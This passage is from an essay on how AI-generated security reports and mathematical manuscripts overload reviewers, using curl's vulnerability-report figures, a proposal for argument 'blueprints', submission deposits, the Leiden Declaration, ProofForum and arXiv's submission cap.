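The reports then improved. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, and many of the others described real bugs that did not threaten security. Ending the payments may have discouraged some careless senders, but Stenberg, posting online as bagder, wrote that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

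The better reports created more work. Stenberg (2026) notes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that the team could dismiss many of the bad ones quickly, whereas a good one takes longer to assess. If it is right, somebody also has to write a patch, work out when the error entered the code, and publish an advisory. In *The pressure*, written when more than one report was arriving each day, Stenberg describes spending almost every working day on them and worrying about the team's health.

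In October the rate reached about ten reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. If each report takes six hours, ten a day require 420 hours a week, or 60 hours from each of seven people. At the 2025 rate, the whole team would have needed about 21 hours a week. The capacity condition does not depend on the share of reports that are correct, so a team can fall behind even when the reports are good.

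In November the team assessed 45 suspected vulnerabilities from an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the results.

| Verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something worth fixing, but only 11% identified a vulnerability, partly because the team had recently become stricter about what counts as one. Many of the bugs occurred only in circumstances that no user had ever encountered. Judging whether such a bug is a security risk requires knowing how people use curl, so the maintainers still had to assess every report.

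By early December Anthropic's service had sent 25 more findings. The team put them off until after its next release, which already had 19 vulnerabilities to announce, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 5 December 2026.

### Recording the argument once

Reviewers could handle more papers if each took less time to check. Much of that time goes into the reconstruction Ma describes, because it is hard to see in prose how the parts of an argument fit together. For example, a limitation may appear in one paragraph but not beside the claim it affects. If a model wrote the paper, possibly nobody has worked out how the parts fit together.

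Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with the paper, a file that lists the claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions separately and records how they support or contradict one another. A reviewer who doubts a claim can attach an objection to it, and the author can answer it there. Software flags some faults, such as a claim marked as supported when nothing in the file supports it. The idea comes from a tool that Lean users have for dividing a long proof into short statements that different people can formalise.

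A blueprint of Fukui's magic square proof might have contained a link from "these polynomials are not squares" to "these polynomials never take square values". A number theorist could have questioned that link without reading all sixty pages. But if Fukui had put both statements in one entry, the gap would have been as hard to see as it was in the prose. Ma acknowledges that a poorly divided argument can hide its real difficulty, and that software can't reliably detect this.

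If a blueprint takes the author 15 hours and saves each reader 4, it saves time overall once four people check the paper. Nobody knows the real figures yet. Ma has built a working prototype and used it to make a blueprint of the proposal itself, but has not measured how long authors need, or whether reviewers work faster or find more errors. Journals might demand blueprints without reducing the reviewers' work.

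Ma expects AI agents to do much of the work of making blueprints, so a careless author could generate a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper. Blueprints would therefore not bring back the old filter. Ma claims only that they would make some inconsistencies easier to find.

### Charging the sender

A fee would make authors consider the time it takes to check their papers. The weak paper in the earlier example took 5 hours to write and was worth 40 hours to its author, so a fee worth more than 35 hours of work would deter its submission. The strong paper's author would have to pay the same fee.

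A deposit that the journal returns on acceptance would be fairer. The weak paper's author has an 80% chance of losing it, so a deposit worth 44 hours is enough that submitting is no longer worthwhile. The strong paper's author has only a 10% chance of losing it, and so loses 4.4 hours' worth on average. But some good researchers could not afford to risk a week's pay, and journals also reject correct papers for being unimportant.

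Stenberg considered charging a small fee for reports to curl and decided against it for the time being. International payments and disputes would create more work, and a fee would keep out some people who had found real problems.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, asks authors for effort instead of money. It asks them to disclose their use of AI, give complete references, and provide formal proofs where feasible, and it holds them solely responsible for correctness. It also suggests that mathematical organisations could require a human description of the central arguments or an outside review before submission.

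Complete references and formal proofs would save referees time. Disclosure helps less. It may prompt a referee to look for invented citations, but the referee still has to read the proof, and a dishonest author can leave the disclosure out. An outside review before submission would keep some bad papers from reaching the journal, but it would take time from other mathematicians, possibly the same ones the journal would have asked to referee.

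The declaration also says that mathematicians must keep publishing results in peer-reviewed outlets, because a press release or blog post is no substitute for scrutiny. This would protect standards, but it would also lengthen the queue for review. If OpenAI had sent its 722 manuscripts to journals, editors would have had to find referees for all of them.

### Separate venues and new volunteers

In *ProofForum*, Marco Trombetti (2026), a mathematician in Naples, proposes a public site dedicated to AI-generated proofs, where people can point out gaps, repair or simplify arguments, and eventually certify proofs. The site would credit the person who checks or explains a proof separately from the person who generated it. A record of failed attempts could also stop people from paying to repeat them.

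Trombetti has uploaded AI-generated papers that claim to solve open problems in group theory, without having checked every detail. At a journal, referees would have to do that checking. On ProofForum, nobody has to read a paper, so an unread paper takes no reviewer's time but remains unchecked. The site's success depends on whether credit for checking attracts people who would not otherwise do it.

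curl's recent experience is mildly encouraging. Since 26 October its team has asked people to report all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that each report will take as much work as before and that attackers can read them too, but hopes more people will share the work. By late November, volunteers were taking on many of the public bug reports. More than 200 people had contributed code during the year, a record, and many seemed to have had help from AI, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 21 November 2026. But somebody has to review the volunteers' code as well, and Stenberg now spends more time on that.

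### What limits keep out

A limit on submissions also blocks correct work. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap makes the pace of published science depend on moderators' time, even though AI and automated laboratories let some researchers get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers count towards the cap, so an author whose two submissions are rejected has to wait until the next month to post a third, even if it is correct.

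The objection is strongest for unusually productive researchers. Most authors write fewer than two papers a month, and the cap may get their papers reviewed sooner if it shortens the queue. The cap also means that submitting one paper can again delay another, so an author with ten manuscripts has to choose which two to send first. The cap improves the average quality of submissions only if authors can tell which of their manuscripts are good, or if the people who submit the most tend to send the worst papers, as Dietterich's account suggests.

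arXiv's endorsement rule is harder on newcomers, because someone with a correct proof and no contacts in the field may struggle to find an endorser. The Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to welcome people from other disciplines and make their standards easier to understand, but newcomers need more of reviewers' time than established authors do. curl now lets each contributor have only two proposed changes open at once, whoever they are and whether or not they use AI. A newcomer can still take part, and the maintainers have time to help with each change.

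How much harm a limit does depends on what happens to the work it excludes. A paper that reaches arXiv a month late usually does little harm, but a delayed security report can leave a hole open while it waits. In October 2026 one report led curl's team to bring forward a release that fixed 22 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, rated one of them as high severity, only the third since 2021. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejects the advice the team often gets to ignore AI-written reports, because following it would leave users exposed to real vulnerabilities.
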